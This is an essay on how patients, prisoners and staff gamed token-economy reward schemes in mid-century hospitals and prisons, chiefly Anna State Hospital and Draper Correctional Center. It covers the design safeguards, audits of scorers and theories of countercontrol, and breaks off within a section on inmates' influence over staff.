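# How people in token economies gamed the rewards meant to shape them

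## What a token economy is and how it can be gamed

A token economy gives people tokens or points for specified behaviour and lets them exchange these for goods or privileges. Most recipients are people in institutions, such as psychiatric patients, prisoners and pupils in special classes. The tokens can be coins, stickers, stamps or marks on a card, and they have little or no value outside the place that issues them. American psychologists set up the first schemes called token economies in mental hospitals in the early 1960s, and schools, reformatories and prisons soon copied them.

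The idea comes from operant conditioning, the study of how the consequences of a behaviour change its frequency, which the American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed with laboratory animals. A consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent is called a reinforcer. Food works as a reinforcer without any teaching, but a token becomes one only when the person or animal has learned what it buys, so psychologists call it a conditioned reinforcer. The contingency is the rule that the reward comes only if the behaviour has occurred. When the reward stops coming, the behaviour usually dwindles, a process called extinction. *The Use of Variable Ratio Reinforcement in a Token Program* (Prosser, 1974), a New Zealand master's thesis with a long review of the early schemes, traces the experimental work to the 1930s, when two researchers taught chimpanzees to put chips into a slot for grapes. The animals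 then learned to lift weights for the chips alone.

### The ward at Anna State Hospital

On a ward of Anna State Hospital in Illinois, Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin built the model that most later schemes followed. Their patients were about 45 women with chronic psychosis. The median patient was about 50 and had spent some 16 years in hospital. According to *Of Rights and Reinforcers* (Wexler, 1974), a law professor's study of such programmes, the patients' apathy and dependency troubled Ayllon and Azrin, who wanted them to be active and neatly dressed.

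They began by choosing target behaviours, the things the scheme would pay for. At Anna these were self-care and jobs around the hospital. Critics complained that paying patients to do chores saved the hospital labour and treated nobody, and Wexler thought the complaint had some force. But whatever a chore's therapeutic value, an observer can tell whether somebody has done it. In *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* (1975), Ayllon says one defining feature of a token economy is that the designer describes the problem as something a person does and not as a state of mind. His example is a child with "school phobia", whom the behaviour therapist treats as a child with low or zero attendance, which can be counted.

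Ayllon and Azrin next chose the back-up reinforcers, the things a token would buy, by watching what the patients did when left alone. They relied on the psychologist David Premack's principle that an activity people do often can reward one they do seldom. Some patients hoarded belongings under their mattresses, so the ward began to sell keys to a locked cabinet. For those who hid in corners to be by themselves, the ward offered a portable screen to put in front of the bed, or the use of a bedroom with a door. Patients could also buy walks, films, religious services, writing materials, a personal chair and an appointment with a psychologist.

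Tokens motivate patients only if the patients lack what the tokens can buy. A patient who already has a locked cabinet won't work for one, and Wexler pointed out that a system of rewards has to begin with deprivation, a fact its promoters often left out. Patton State Hospital in California went further than Anna and charged new patients one token for a meal and one for permission to go to bed.

Then the designer sets wages and prices. Athabasca University's *Token Economies*, a teaching guide, gives the usual rule for wages, which is to pay more for behaviour that is strenuous, tedious or unpleasant. The ratio of prices to wages is what matters to the recipient, because it determines how much they must do for a given reward. Allen and Kupfer's *Token Reinforcement*, a short history for behaviour analysts, divides the arrangement into three linked rules: what a person must do to get a token,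 what must happen before tokens can be exchanged, and how many tokens each item costs. A designer can change any of these rules without changing the others. Many schemes also fine people tokens for unwanted behaviour, which is called a response cost.

After that, the same steps repeat. A patient does the job, an attendant checks it against the written criterion and hands over the tokens, and the patient spends them.

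### Why tokens and not cigarettes

An attendant cannot give a patient a film or a walk in the grounds the moment she finishes washing the dishes, and a reward that arrives hours later has less effect on what she does next. Ayllon and Azrin (1965), in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*, write that the purpose of the tokens is to bridge this delay between the behaviour and the reinforcement. The attendant also doesn't need to know what each patient wants, since one can exchange her tokens for cigarettes and another for privacy. Patients can also save tokens, so many small pieces of work can earn one large reward.

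A token that anyone can spend at any time on whatever they like is useful to a thief for the same reasons it is useful to the patient who earned it. Direct rewards largely avoid this problem, since nobody can steal a walk that a patient has already taken. The problem grows as tokens become more convenient to spend.

### Did the payment cause the behaviour?

Ayllon and Azrin tested this by stopping and then restarting payment for work with the same patients. Psychologists call this a reversal design, written ABA or, with one more switch, ABAB. If patients stop working when the payment stops and start again when it returns, a general improvement in their health is a poor explanation for the work, because their health would not follow the experiment's timetable.

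They ran six experiments. In one, the attendants paid patients before the day's work instead of after it, and the patients stopped going to their jobs. In another, the researchers eliminated tokens and let patients have for free everything that tokens had bought. Job performance fell significantly, though ten of 36 patients kept working at a reduced level. Prosser notes that they may have done so for the attendants' company. When two jobs paid different amounts, the patients chose the better-paid one, even if they had not preferred it before. Across the experiments, performance fell close to zero when rewards didn't depend on work and recovered almost at once when they did again.

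This evidence has some weaknesses. The staff gave new instructions at the start of each phase, so the patients were responding to those as well as to the tokens, and the psychologist Alan Kazdin argued in 1973 that the speed of the changes could not be attributed to the tokens alone. Self-care hardly changed when the staff introduced or withdrew tokens. The result for jobs is still hard to explain without the tokens, since instructions usually start a behaviour more easily than they sustain it.

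The experiment with advance payment also suggests how stolen tokens would affect work, although it was not designed to test this. A patient who has taken her neighbour's tokens can go shopping without working first, just like a patient who has been paid in advance. If free tokens stopped patients at Anna from working, dishonestly obtained tokens should do the same, at least if a patient can get enough of them to buy what she wants. The experiment in which the goods themselves became free suggests that stealing goods from the store cupboard would have much the same effect. A token economy therefore has to offer attractive rewards and also prevent patients from getting them without earning them.

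### Three parties and three routes

A machine rewarded Skinner's pigeons, but in a token economy people give out the rewards. The recipient is the patient, prisoner or pupil whose behaviour the scheme is meant to change. The front-line staff are the aides, officers or teachers who watch the recipients, score their behaviour and hand out tokens. The designer is the psychologist or manager who writes the rules and supervises the staff, usually from elsewhere. Ayllon and Azrin counted it as an achievement that objective criteria let ordinary attendants run the programme. This made the method cheap enough to spread, but it also meant that the designer knew the ward largely through the attendants' records.

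The recipient, the designer and the front-line staff each control one step between behaviour and reward. The recipient carries the token from the place of work to the shop, which has to be able to trust that the token is genuine and that the person spending it earned it. The designer relies on the score being true. The front-line staff have to be willing to refuse the reward when, for example, the bed is unmade, because otherwise the reward doesn't depend on the behaviour. Gaming here means getting the reward without the behaviour it was meant to encourage, and it can happen at each of these steps.

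People in a token economy can get tokens without doing the required work by forging them, stealing them or trading for them. To prevent forgery, the method's founders wanted a token that patients could not copy. Trade is the least obvious form of gaming because the tokens are real and somebody earned them. But a patient who sells her cigarettes for tokens, or collects them as a gambling debt, can buy a reward such as a walk without having worked, so the reward no longer depends on her behavior.

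People can earn genuine tokens by falsifying the scores or records behind them. Recipients who mark one another's work can agree to be generous, or a recipient and an aide can agree to record a job that nobody did. Such collusion thrives where the designer cannot check the record. Some schemes rely heavily on recipients' own reports. *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners* describes an Italian prison where prisoners earned a sticker for each day without aggression, self-injury or damage to property. Each evening, staff asked every man to report on his own day, praised accurate answers and corrected others. This check works only for conduct that an officer has seen or heard about.

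The remaining way to game a token economy is to pressure the staff who hand out the tokens. An aide may know that a bed is unmade but hand over the token anyway to avoid an hour of shouting, a complaint to the supervisor or the loss of a patient's goodwill. This differs from collusion because the aide gains nothing except peace. Milan, Wood and colleagues (1974), who ran a token economy in an Alabama prison, describe something similar in prisons generally in *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Imprisoned Adult Felon*. They write that inmates resist control by deceiving staff, coercing other inmates and, in some cases, using "elaborate shaping procedures" on officers. Shaping means training someone by rewarding small steps towards the conduct one wants. Milan and colleagues blamed punishment for these habits and offered token economies as the remedy, but their introduction largely assumes that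 the habits disappear when rewards replace threats.

Some incidents involve more than one of these routes, and others involve none. An aide who gives in every morning may end up writing false scores to hide it, and then both the score and the refusal have failed. Ayllon mentions a hospital classroom for disturbed adolescents where a token economy meant to raise productivity produced more work of lower quality. The tokens were presumably genuine and the count correct, but the designer had chosen the wrong thing to count. If the pupils were rushing on purpose, they were gaming the scheme without needing to deceive anyone.

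### What is not gaming

Many recipients defeated a scheme without gaming it. When Patton State Hospital began charging for meals, patients told the nurses that the state had to feed them and that turning them away from the dining room was illegal. This was open refusal rather than gaming, because the patients challenged the rules publicly and the records stayed accurate.

Wexler reports that eight of the 44 patients at Anna, or 18%, did not respond to the programme at all and did little of their own accord except eat and sleep. Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future schemes might have to charge tokens for food and beds to reach such people, and several hospitals did so. This may have motivated some patients who did not care about films or cabinets, but it also raised the stakes for everyone else on the ward and gave them more reason to find a way around the charge.

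Gaming can be harder to detect from a scheme's records than refusal or a failure to respond. Patients who refuse or do not respond earn few tokens, so the failure shows in the totals. But if half the patients on a ward have arranged with the aides to receive tokens they have not earned, the totals can be the same as on a ward where the treatment is working. Someone has to check whether the beds have been made to tell the two wards apart.

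### How far the schemes spread

By December 1969, US Veterans Administration hospitals had 27 token economies with 937 patients. A survey published in 1972 found eight more in Britain and Ireland. Liberman (2000), in *The Token Economy*, puts the number at 110 across the United States and Western Europe during the expansion of the 1960s and 1970s. By 1975, Ayllon could cite schemes for schoolchildren with and without intellectual disabilities, delinquents, young offenders and adult prisoners. The hospital programmes later declined, but Allen and Kupfer say token programmes are close to universal in behaviour analysts' services today.

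The published record is less informative than these numbers suggest. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a recent paper on reinforcement learning and behaviour analysis, cites a systematic review of 96 token-economy studies in which only 18 described all the main parts of the procedure well enough for others to repeat it. Studies that don't explain how tokens were given out and exchanged are unlikely to say much about token theft.

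Explanations of why token economies failed differ over which part broke down and why. One is that the design was at fault, because the tokens were easy to copy or the criteria were loose, and that a more careful designer would have had no trouble. Another is that recipients learn to push back against the people controlling them, which Skinner called countercontrol. A third is that the recipients hardly matter, and schemes fail because the staff tire, the supervisors stop checking and the institution loses interest. Each explanation implies a different repair. Making tokens impossible to forge doesn't help an aide who is afraid to say no, and finding a braver aide helps little if the hospital has stopped reading the scores.

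## The view that gaming is a design fault

Behaviour analysts explain gaming the same way they explain bed-making, by its consequences. If a patient can take a neighbour's tokens from a bedside table and spend them at the ward shop, the scheme rewards theft as reliably as it rewards washing dishes, whatever the designer intended. On this view, a theft reveals what the rules actually reward, and the designer's job is to find where that differs from what was intended and change the rule. This explanation doesn't require a theory about the character of prisoners or about how much people resent being managed.

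An obvious weakness of this argument is that after any failure a critic can think of a rule that would have prevented it, so bad design can be blamed for every failure. Supporters of the view therefore need a scheme whose designers put safeguards in beforehand and in which little gaming followed. A case where the designer changed the rule behind a loophole, kept the same people, and then found less gaming would be stronger evidence. The scheme that Milan and his colleagues ran at Draper prison in Alabama provides some evidence of both kinds.

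### Advice from the early designers

Ayllon and Azrin advised using a token that patients could not copy. This addresses forgery but little else, because patients can still steal or trade the tokens. To prevent theft and trade as well, a designer has to tie each token to its owner or do without physical tokens.

The psychologist John Burchard, who ran a token programme for delinquent youths with intellectual disabilities, wanted target behaviours to leave a physical trace. An attendant and her supervisor can inspect the same made bed at different times and compare their scores. An hour without swearing leaves no trace, so the score depends on the word of whoever was in the room, as in the Italian prison scheme described in *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners*.

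Richard Steffy and John Atthowe, psychologists who worked on hospital programmes, favoured letting recipients help to write the rules. The reasoning is that people who have agreed to a price have less reason to cheat. Milan and colleagues give a second reason, more closely related to loopholes. Prisoners know how the prison works from the inmates' side, and can tell a researcher things he might otherwise take years to learn, or never learn. At Draper the staff included an ex-offender and held regular meetings where the men could complain about the scheme and suggest changes.

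### The cellblock at Draper

Draper Correctional Center was a maximum-security prison at Elmore, Alabama, mostly for younger men serving their first or second felony sentence. The researchers ran their 420-day project on the upper floor of one wing from November 1970 to February 1972, with money from the US Department of Labor. Fifty-six men lived there during the project, about 22 on an average day, and the typical man stayed a little over three months. The token economy covered the hours when they were not at prison jobs or in training, seven on a weekday and sixteen at weekends. Ayllon later wrote a book with Milan that recommended such methods to prison staff. A review of the book, *The Token Economy in Prison Settings* (1981), called their own research in two state prisons its most important part.

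The tokens were points in a bank account. Each man had a book of cheques printed with his account number. When he completed a task, a staff member told him how many points to add to his balance and wrote the same figure on a master sheet, so there were always two records of his earnings. He wrote a cheque to watch television and dropped it into a box at the door of the television room. He handed one to the storekeeper to buy a coffee. Every morning the staff posted a list of what each man had earned and spent the day before and his remaining balance. Milan and colleagues chose this arrangement because it stopped men from passing points to one another, which made it harder to "bootleg" the rewards, or get them without doing the work first.

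A man earned 60 points for each of four morning tasks: getting up on time, making his bed, cleaning the area around it and looking neat. Cleaning jobs around the cellblock earned him another 120. An hour in the television room, poolroom or lounge cost 60 points, and time in the rest of the prison cost a point a minute. In the canteen, a coffee cost 50, a soft drink 150, a ham and cheese sandwich 300 and a pack of cigarettes 450. A man who did every chore earned 360 points, enough for six hours of television but not for a pack of cigarettes. To buy cigarettes, he had to save his points or earn more by studying in the evening programme, at roughly two points a minute.

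Milan and colleagues used fines only to protect the points system itself. If the staff found a man in the television room without a cheque in the box, they fined him the price of the hour, and he then had to either pay to stay or leave. If he left the cellblock without punching the time clock, they charged him from the last moment anyone could show he had been there. Overdrawn accounts paid interest at 10% a day, which doubles an unpaid debt in little more than a week. A man in debt could still eat, see visitors and get medical care, but he could not use the canteen or the recreation rooms, or spend time in the rest of the prison, until he had cleared the debt.

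The researchers closed one loophole before anybody had used it. Some weeks into the scheme, a quarter of the men had saved more than a month's basic earnings. They were still doing their chores, but they could have stopped working and lived on their savings, much like the patients at Anna whom the attendants had paid in advance. The researchers announced that nobody could carry more than 600 points from one week into the next, except in a special account for ordering goods from the Sears and Penney's catalogues. The average Monday balance fell from about 2,400 points to about 300.

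The accounts did leave some ways around the scheme. A prisoner cannot give away points held in a cheque account, but he can spend them on cigarettes and give those away, and almost anyone in a prison values cigarettes. The prison's own store also sold much the same goods as the canteen for cash, so a prisoner whose family sent money could buy cigarettes without earning points for tasks such as making his bed. Milan and colleagues had themselves written that a reward is of little use if people can get it without going through the scheme, and they wanted the prison to stop selling goods for profit and run its store like the canteen. Even with this competition, the men spent more of their points in the canteen than on anything else.

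### Checking the man who kept the score

Secure accounts don't help if the scores are false. On most weekday mornings, a single correctional officer did the scoring at Draper. He did not fully share the researchers' commitment to strict scoring, and they knew that he was sometimes harder on some men than on others.

They began by writing criteria that left the scorer little to decide. A man counted as up if no part of him was touching a bed. His bed counted as made if the sheets and first blanket were tucked in tightly on all sides, the second blanket was folded at the foot, and the pillow lay flat at the head. Dressers had to be free of dust to the touch, and chins free of stubble. The scorer passed or failed each task as a whole, told the man what was wrong, and let him correct it and earn the full number of tokens.

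To check the officer's scoring, a researcher then toured the cellblock with him on 28 mornings, and each scored every man separately before either told the man his result. They agreed on 96% of the scores on average. The lowest agreement was 56%, for personal appearance on one of the last of these mornings.

On a joint tour, the officer might have followed the criteria while a researcher was beside him and gone back to his own standards the next day. The simplest test would have been to compare his scores on joint mornings with his scores on mornings alone. The researchers rejected it because the men might also have behaved differently in front of two inspectors, and the comparison could not have separated the two effects.

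Milan and colleagues instead measured how often the officer's scores agreed across two consecutive days when he scored alone. They then did the same for two consecutive days, usually in the same week, when the officer scored alone on the first and a researcher scored alone on the second. The men's conduct changes from one day to the next, which lowers both figures. If the officer was also using standards of his own, the second figure should be lower than the first. In 18 such comparisons, the officer agreed with himself on 86% to 90% of scores, depending on the task, and with the researcher on 87% to 90%. They found no significant difference on any of the four tasks.

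This audit was careful and much better than taking the officer's word, but it is less conclusive than the percentages suggest. In the long final phase of payment, the men passed about 94% of their inspections. Two inspectors who each passed 94% of tasks at random would agree about 89% of the time. Agreement on the joint tours was higher, at 96%, but the comparisons between separate days could easily have missed an officer who was lenient with two or three friends.

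A sympathetic officer would have been most tempted to overlook faults in the phases of the main experiment where the researchers hoped to see improvement. In those phases a man lost 60 points if his bed failed inspection, while in others he got his points whatever his score. Milan and colleagues list their 28 joint checks by number, not by phase, so a reader cannot tell how closely they checked the officer's scoring when points depended on it.

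### What the payments changed

The first experiment asked whether paying for the four morning tasks made the men do them. It ran through thirteen phases, in this order:

| Phase | Days | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Praise and reminders only | 11 | 66.4% |
| The officer uses threats and extra work | 9 | 63.7% |
| Praise and reminders only | 5 | 68.6% |
| 60 points per task, done or not | 35 | 74.7% |
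| 60 points per completed task | 28 | 86.0% |
| 90 points per completed task | 16 | 89.6% |
| 60 points per completed task | 19 | 93.6% |
| 60 points per task, done or not | 28 | 78.1% |
| No points for these tasks | 12 | 65.0% |
| 60 points per task, done or not | 14 | 67.4% |
| 60 points per completed task | 177 | 94.1% |
| The same, after notice that the scheme would end | 7 | 93.7% |
| Praise and reminders only, scheme over | 48 | 81.3% |

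The officer had asked for the second phase. He kept insisting that he could get the men to do better, so the researchers gave him nine days to try threats, ultimatums, curses and extra work. Nothing improved. However, the researchers had not let him use his most serious punishment, writing disciplinary reports, and they accept that a prison's full range of punishments might work as well as tokens or better. A later episode on the same cellblock supports them. According to *Experimental Manpower Laboratory for Corrections* (1973), a report by the Rehabilitation Research Foundation, the organisation behind the Draper project, the prison told an officer to write up any man who left his bed unmade, with solitary confinement as the penalty for a second offence. Nearly all the men made their beds on the days he was on duty. They also volunteered for fewer cleaning jobs and got into more fights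 and arguments, and both measures returned to their earlier levels once he had gone.

The phases that matter most for the design view are those in which the men got their points whether or not they did the work. When the scheme opened, its novelty raised performance to 82% for a couple of weeks, but performance then fell to 67%, about the same as without tokens. Once the points depended on the work, performance rose above 90%. Free points did very little to increase bed-making at Draper, so the rules against unearned points mattered there for the same reason as at Anna.

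Performance fell gradually after the scheme ended. It averaged 86% over the first half of the last phase and 77% over the second, when it was no longer significantly better than before the tokens were introduced. Milan and colleagues had expected this, and said they had never set out to build a habit that would outlast the tokens. The safeguards therefore have to last as long as the scheme does, because the men never come to make their beds at the same rate without tokens.

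In the second experiment, the researchers tested how much to pay. They chose attendance at the evening television news, which hardly anyone watched. To earn points, a man had to be in the room when the programme began and stay for the full hour, while a staff member took names and watched the door. When the news cost 60 points, like any other programme, nobody came. When it was free, 12% of the men came. A payment of 60 points drew 44%, and 120 points drew 65%. Doubling the payment again to 240 points did not raise attendance further, with 61% coming. As the researchers lowered the payment in steps, attendance fell, reaching 0.2% when the men again had to pay to watch. Most men either came regularly or hardly came at all, and they differed in how large a payment it took for them to start coming.

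Designers whose schemes are in trouble usually try paying more first, but Milan and colleagues concluded that this will often fail. Raising the payment for the morning tasks from 60 to 90 points had also failed. Higher payments make a false score worth more, too, so raising wages to fix poor performance may strengthen the incentive to cheat. The news experiment offers a smaller lesson about what to count. Its stated purpose was to keep prisoners in touch with a changing society, but the researchers measured how many were in the room. The rules made it nearly impossible to collect the points without sitting through the programme, and they did nothing to make anyone listen.

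### Slipping past the clock

The men at Draper did find one reliable way to cheat, and it is the best evidence for the design view. They had to spend a point for each minute away from the cellblock, as recorded by a time clock, so they began to slip out without punching their cards. When staff caught them, they offered no excuse. When pressed, they explained that the staff missed most of these trips, so a man who was fined occasionally still kept more points than one who followed the rule. Milan and colleagues say that this became a game in which the men guessed when the next check would come and the staff tried to be unpredictable.

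More frequent checks would have taken staff away from other duties, and the researchers disliked the idea of heavier fines. Instead, they rewarded honesty with what the men had been stealing, free time off the cellblock. Each day without a detected violation earned half an hour, to be used the following Sunday. Milan, Throckmorton and colleagues (1979) later published the work in *Contingency Management in a Cellblock Token Economy* as an alternative to intensifying punishment.

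They also made the checks properly random. After each round of the cellblock, the staff member drew one of seven shuffled cards, marked from zero to 60 minutes in steps of ten, and set a timer for the next round.

With random checks alone, the staff detected 0.018 violations per man per hour, excluding an unusually bad first day, or nearly three per weekday among the 22 men. With the reward added, the rate fell to 0.007, or about one a day, and it stayed there for two weeks after the reward ended. Then the researchers told the staff to put the cards away and go back to checking every 30 to 45 minutes as they saw fit. On three later days they brought the cards back without warning, and the rate was 0.017.

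This is close to what the design view predicts. The men told the researchers what calculation they were making, the researchers changed its terms, and the men behaved differently. The relapse also fits, since Milan and colleagues thought that staff had become careless about checking once they no longer had a timer to obey, and that the men had noticed. The evidence is limited, because the figures count only the violations that staff detected and three days is a small sample. The published averages imply a rate of about 0.12 on the first day, when the random checks took the men by surprise, and this may be the best estimate of how often they had been slipping out all along. If so, part of the improvement survived, because the three surprise days at the end caught far fewer men than the first one had.

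A second gap opened in 1972, in the next round of the project, when punch cards replaced the cheques. Each man got a new card every day, which the staff punched when he earned points and marked when he spent them. The men also carried separate time cards for the recreation rooms. They handed these in only when the cards were full, and many turned out to have spent more than they had earned. The staff began to collect the time cards every day before the store opened, and the number of men kept out of the store by debt fell almost to zero. The Rehabilitation Research Foundation concluded that a designer should keep the system exact even when this makes more work for the staff, as it did here.

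### How far the Draper result reaches

In 1973 a federal body, the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals, doubted that tokens belonged in a reformatory. It observed that the method came from mental hospitals, "where the problems of manipulation for secondary gains are not so prominent". It meant that prisoners would be better than patients at manipulating the system for their own ends. Milan and colleagues quoted the warning and presented the work at Draper as a thorough examination of such doubts. They concluded that the principles of behaviour were "no less applicable to the adult offender" than to anyone else.

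The experiments show that prisoners respond to payment, which the commission had not denied, and a prisoner who responds keenly to payment is especially likely to look for an easier way to get it. Apart from the trips past the time clock, the researchers did not count manipulation. They say that the cheque accounts prevented transfers between prisoners, but this describes how the accounts worked, and they did not look for side deals. In token schemes elsewhere, thieves and traders did get round the rules.

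Draper was also an easy place to succeed. The first 33 men had volunteered, though for a linked job-training project rather than for the cellblock itself. The researchers drew the 23 later arrivals, who had not volunteered, at random from the rest of the prison. But anyone who disliked the scheme could ask for a transfer and usually left within a week, so the men most inclined to fight it had an easier option. The unit was small enough for one person to inspect every bed before breakfast, and outside researchers with a professional interest in accurate scores were there throughout. The scheme also mostly rewarded tasks that were quick to do and easy to see, such as making a bed, which many men would have found harder to fake convincingly than to do.

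The researchers also kept the stakes low on purpose. Taking part could not change a man's release date, and the rewards were modest so that nobody would feel he had to stay. The researchers even maintained that the scheme had taken away nothing the men were used to having. That is generous to the scheme, because television had been free before it began. The men's entertainment viewing, excluding sport, fell from 9% of the researchers' spot checks to 2% once it cost 60 points an hour. *The cellblock token economy* (Milan and McKee, 1976) discusses how far the scheme disrupted daily life. Still, an hour of television is a small reward to cheat for. In *Managing Prisons Effectively*, Gendreau, Listwan and Kuhns (2011) went back to a "long forgotten" body of work on prison token schemes because policymakers wanted prisoners to earn privileges leading to early release. A prisoner has far more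 reason to cheat for a month of freedom than for a cup of coffee, and the results from Draper don't show how well cheque accounts and paired ratings would prevent cheating when the reward is that large.

The prison's own administrators ran something like the missing test in 1972, when they decided to copy the idea. Farm squad officers were supposed to check each man eight times a day and award a credit if he was working. Men who reported on time got two more credits. A man could exchange a hundred credits for a day off, a telephone call or a meeting with the warden, and if he kept earning he could get a change of job or a hearing on his custody level, which might lead to work release or visits home. These rewards were more valuable than anything in the researchers' canteen. Yet when the researchers tracked the men from their own unit, the share of time they spent working on the farm fell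 steadily while the prison's credits were the only reward. It returned to its original level when the researchers added their own points for the same work.

The comparison is imperfect because the men were still earning the prison's credits while they collected the researchers' points. The Rehabilitation Research Foundation thought the choice of rewards might have played some part, but it mostly blamed the way the prison ran its scheme. The foundation's staff had often seen officers ignore the rules for awarding credits, and it suspected that the prison had not planned for enough training or supervision.

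A behaviour analyst can fairly call this bad design, and say that a complete design includes training the scorers and checking their scores. The checks at Draper worked while researchers were there to make them, and a token scheme in a Tennessee prison got into trouble when supervision lapsed. But supervision does not stay in place the way an account number printed on a man's cheques does. Somebody has to shuffle the cards and set the timer every day, and a designer working elsewhere cannot do it.

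## The view that controlled people gain control in return

People who explain gaming by countercontrol start from the influence recipients have over staff. The officer who shuffles the cards and sets the timer spends the rest of the day among the men he is checking. They can make his shift easy or miserable, and no rule about cheques or time clocks stops them. Supporters of this view accept that loopholes matter, but they expect recipients to pressure the staff as well as exploit the rules, so a designer who closes one loophole should soon find pressure somewhere else.

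### Skinner on control and countercontrol

Skinner set out the idea in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). Force and threats, he wrote, are unpleasant by definition. Gentler methods such as payment also become objectionable when the controller eventually gains at the expense of the person he controls, as Skinner thought usually happened. That person may get angry or do something that hurts the controller. If the controller then eases off, the person is likely to do it again.

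His example is a walker who has to step off the pavement. The walker goes round a fallen branch without much feeling, but may well shout at a group of idlers who are in the way. The inconvenience is the same, but shouting has sometimes made people move. On this account, people learn to resist from the results of resisting, just as patients at Anna learned to do jobs for tokens, so resistance doesn't require a rebellious nature.

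The idea applies less obviously to token economies, which pay people instead of threatening them. In an extract from his 1971 book in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 8* (2022), Skinner expects countercontrol because the most common techniques of control are unpleasant. A scheme built purely on rewards should therefore provoke little of it, which is roughly what Milan and colleagues hoped for. But few token economies relied only on rewards. Patton charged patients for meals, and Draper charged for television that had been free. Skinner counted it as punishment to take away goods a person is used to having when the loss depends on what that person does, and recipients may well have seen these charges the same way.

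Skinner also had a broader idea that doesn't involve resentment. In another extract from that chapter, also published by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he wrote that the scientist's apparatus plainly controls the pigeon, but "we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon". The scientist adjusts the apparatus until the pigeon responds, so the pigeon's behaviour shapes his. In the same way, an attendant who has a quiet morning whenever she approves a questionably made bed is rewarded for approving it, whether or not the patient intends this.

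A crying child controls a parent because the cry is unpleasant and stops when the parent responds, which makes the parent more likely to respond the same way next time. Similarly, a patient on a ward might shout when an aide refuses a token and stop when the aide hands it over. This rewards the patient for shouting and the aide for giving in. After a few such mornings, the aide may hand over the token before the shouting starts, so a visitor would see no sign of pressure.

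In *Countercontrol*, Spencer, King and colleagues (2022) distinguish open aggression from passive resistance, in which people avoid the controller's request or don't respond to it. Either way, the response weakens or punishes the attempt to control. They also describe how other people can reward defiance, as when a pupil refuses a teacher's instruction to wear a mask and wins his classmates' approval.

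This definition fits pressure on staff very well and collusion fairly well. It fits theft and forgery badly, since a patient who copies a token gets the goods without doing anything to the aide. If every kind of cheating counted as countercontrol, it would explain every failure, just as "bad design" can. Spencer and colleagues found that behaviour analysts had left the concept largely unexamined for some seventy years.

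### Davison's reluctant client and Holland's politics

The clinical psychologist Gerald Davison took up the idea in a 1973 chapter, *Counter Control in Behavior Modification*. He was concerned with clients who understand what a programme rewards and choose not to go along with it. Davison argued that treatment depends on the client's willingness to cooperate, whereas a behaviour therapist might blame such a failure on a weak or badly timed reward. This matters more in an institution than in a consulting room, because a committed patient who dislikes a token economy can't stop coming and has to find some other way to refuse. Spencer and colleagues class the chapter as one of a few isolated, conceptual discussions of countercontrol. It gives a reason to look for countercontrol on wards but doesn't measure how much there is.

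James Holland, who had written a textbook with Skinner, gave countercontrol a political meaning. In *Behavior Modification for Prisoners, Patients, and Other People* (Holland, 1974), he objected that token economies and similar schemes in prisons, industry and the army mainly made people more passive and more willing to accept their place. He wanted to teach the techniques to the people being controlled, who could then use them for their own purposes.

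*James G. Holland* (Dittrich, 2019) reviews Holland's political papers from the 1970s. Holland argued that a recipient is not the psychologist's client, because the institution employs the psychologist and sets the goals. He concluded that the target behaviours tend to suit the staff. He admitted he was unsure about hospital wards, since made beds and tidy clothes may also be good for the patients. But he added that they were certainly what Big Nurse wanted, referring to the tyrannical nurse in Ken Kesey's novel *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*.

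Holland predicted in a 1978 paper that where controllers and controlled people want different things, controllers will find it extremely hard to design a scheme in which people can earn the reward only by behaving as intended. Even a scheme that looks entirely positive usually needs some coercion, because prisoners have to stay in the prison and pupils in the school. Holland expected the conflict of interest to keep producing new loopholes, whereas at Draper, Milan and colleagues treated each loophole as a fault that somebody could find and repair.

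Holland sided with the people looking for loopholes. He urged behaviour analysts to help those who were already resisting, and he praised anarchist books that taught sabotage and phone tapping. Dittrich, who thinks Holland's writings place him as a Marxist socialist, points out that behaviour analysts hold many different political views and that their theory doesn't settle which is right. Holland's prediction about loopholes could be correct even if one rejects his politics.

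One of Holland's own remedies can be gamed. He suggested rewarding those in charge for the progress of the people under them, so that teachers would gain when pupils did well and prisons would gain when prisoners reformed. This would bring the two sides' interests closer together. But if teachers also mark the work, they and their pupils both benefit from generous marks, so somebody else has to measure the progress.

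### Guards who need their prisoners

Sociologists had reached a similar view of institutions without any theory of reinforcement. Gresham Sykes studied the maximum-security prison at Trenton, New Jersey, for *The Society of Captives* (1958). He found that the guards, despite having almost total formal power, could not run the prison by force, because they could drag a man to a workshop but could not force him to work well. Threats were weak because the prisoners already had so little that further punishment changed their lives less than an outsider might expect. Rewards were weak because the prison granted mail, visits, recreation and reduced sentences from the start, so prisoners came to see these as rights and guards had little left to give.

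A guard's superiors judged him by the state of his cellblock. Noise, dirt and fights counted against him, so he overlooked minor offences, and in return the prisoners kept the place reasonably calm. Some guards became friendly with the men they saw all day. Others let trusted prisoners take over small duties, one at a time, until the prisoners were doing a good part of the guard's job. Every guard also knew he might be taken hostage in the next riot, and that it would help then not to have made enemies.

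A token economy fixes one of the defects Sykes described. Staff withhold privileges and exchange them for points, so they again have something to give. But the officer still needs a quiet cellblock, and he can now give inmates points in return for keeping it quiet.

Erving Goffman described the inmates' side in *Asylums* (1961), after a year of fieldwork at St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington. He used the term "secondary adjustments" for habitual ways of using forbidden means, or pursuing forbidden ends, to get round what an organisation expects of its members. For example, a patient might take a kitchen job for the extra food. The work gets done and the records are accurate, but the patient has his own reasons for being there. Goffman called such practices "working the system".

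He separated disruptive adjustments, which threaten to wreck or radically change the organisation, from contained ones, which fit into its routine. Contained adjustments can help keep the peace, since people who have found a comfortable arrangement have something to lose. Most gaming in a token economy would be contained, and staff have a reason to tolerate it because a ward where patients quietly trade tokens is easier to run than one where they refuse to take part.

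Neither man studied a token economy, and each based his account mainly on one institution. They explain why staff might give in, but not how far or how often. Later studies of inmates' influence on staff address those questions more directly.

### The claim at its strongest

Staff need recipients' cooperation for things such as a quiet shift, a day's finished laundry and good figures to show a supervisor. Recipients can give or withhold that cooperation, so they always have some reward or threat to use, however few formal rights they have.

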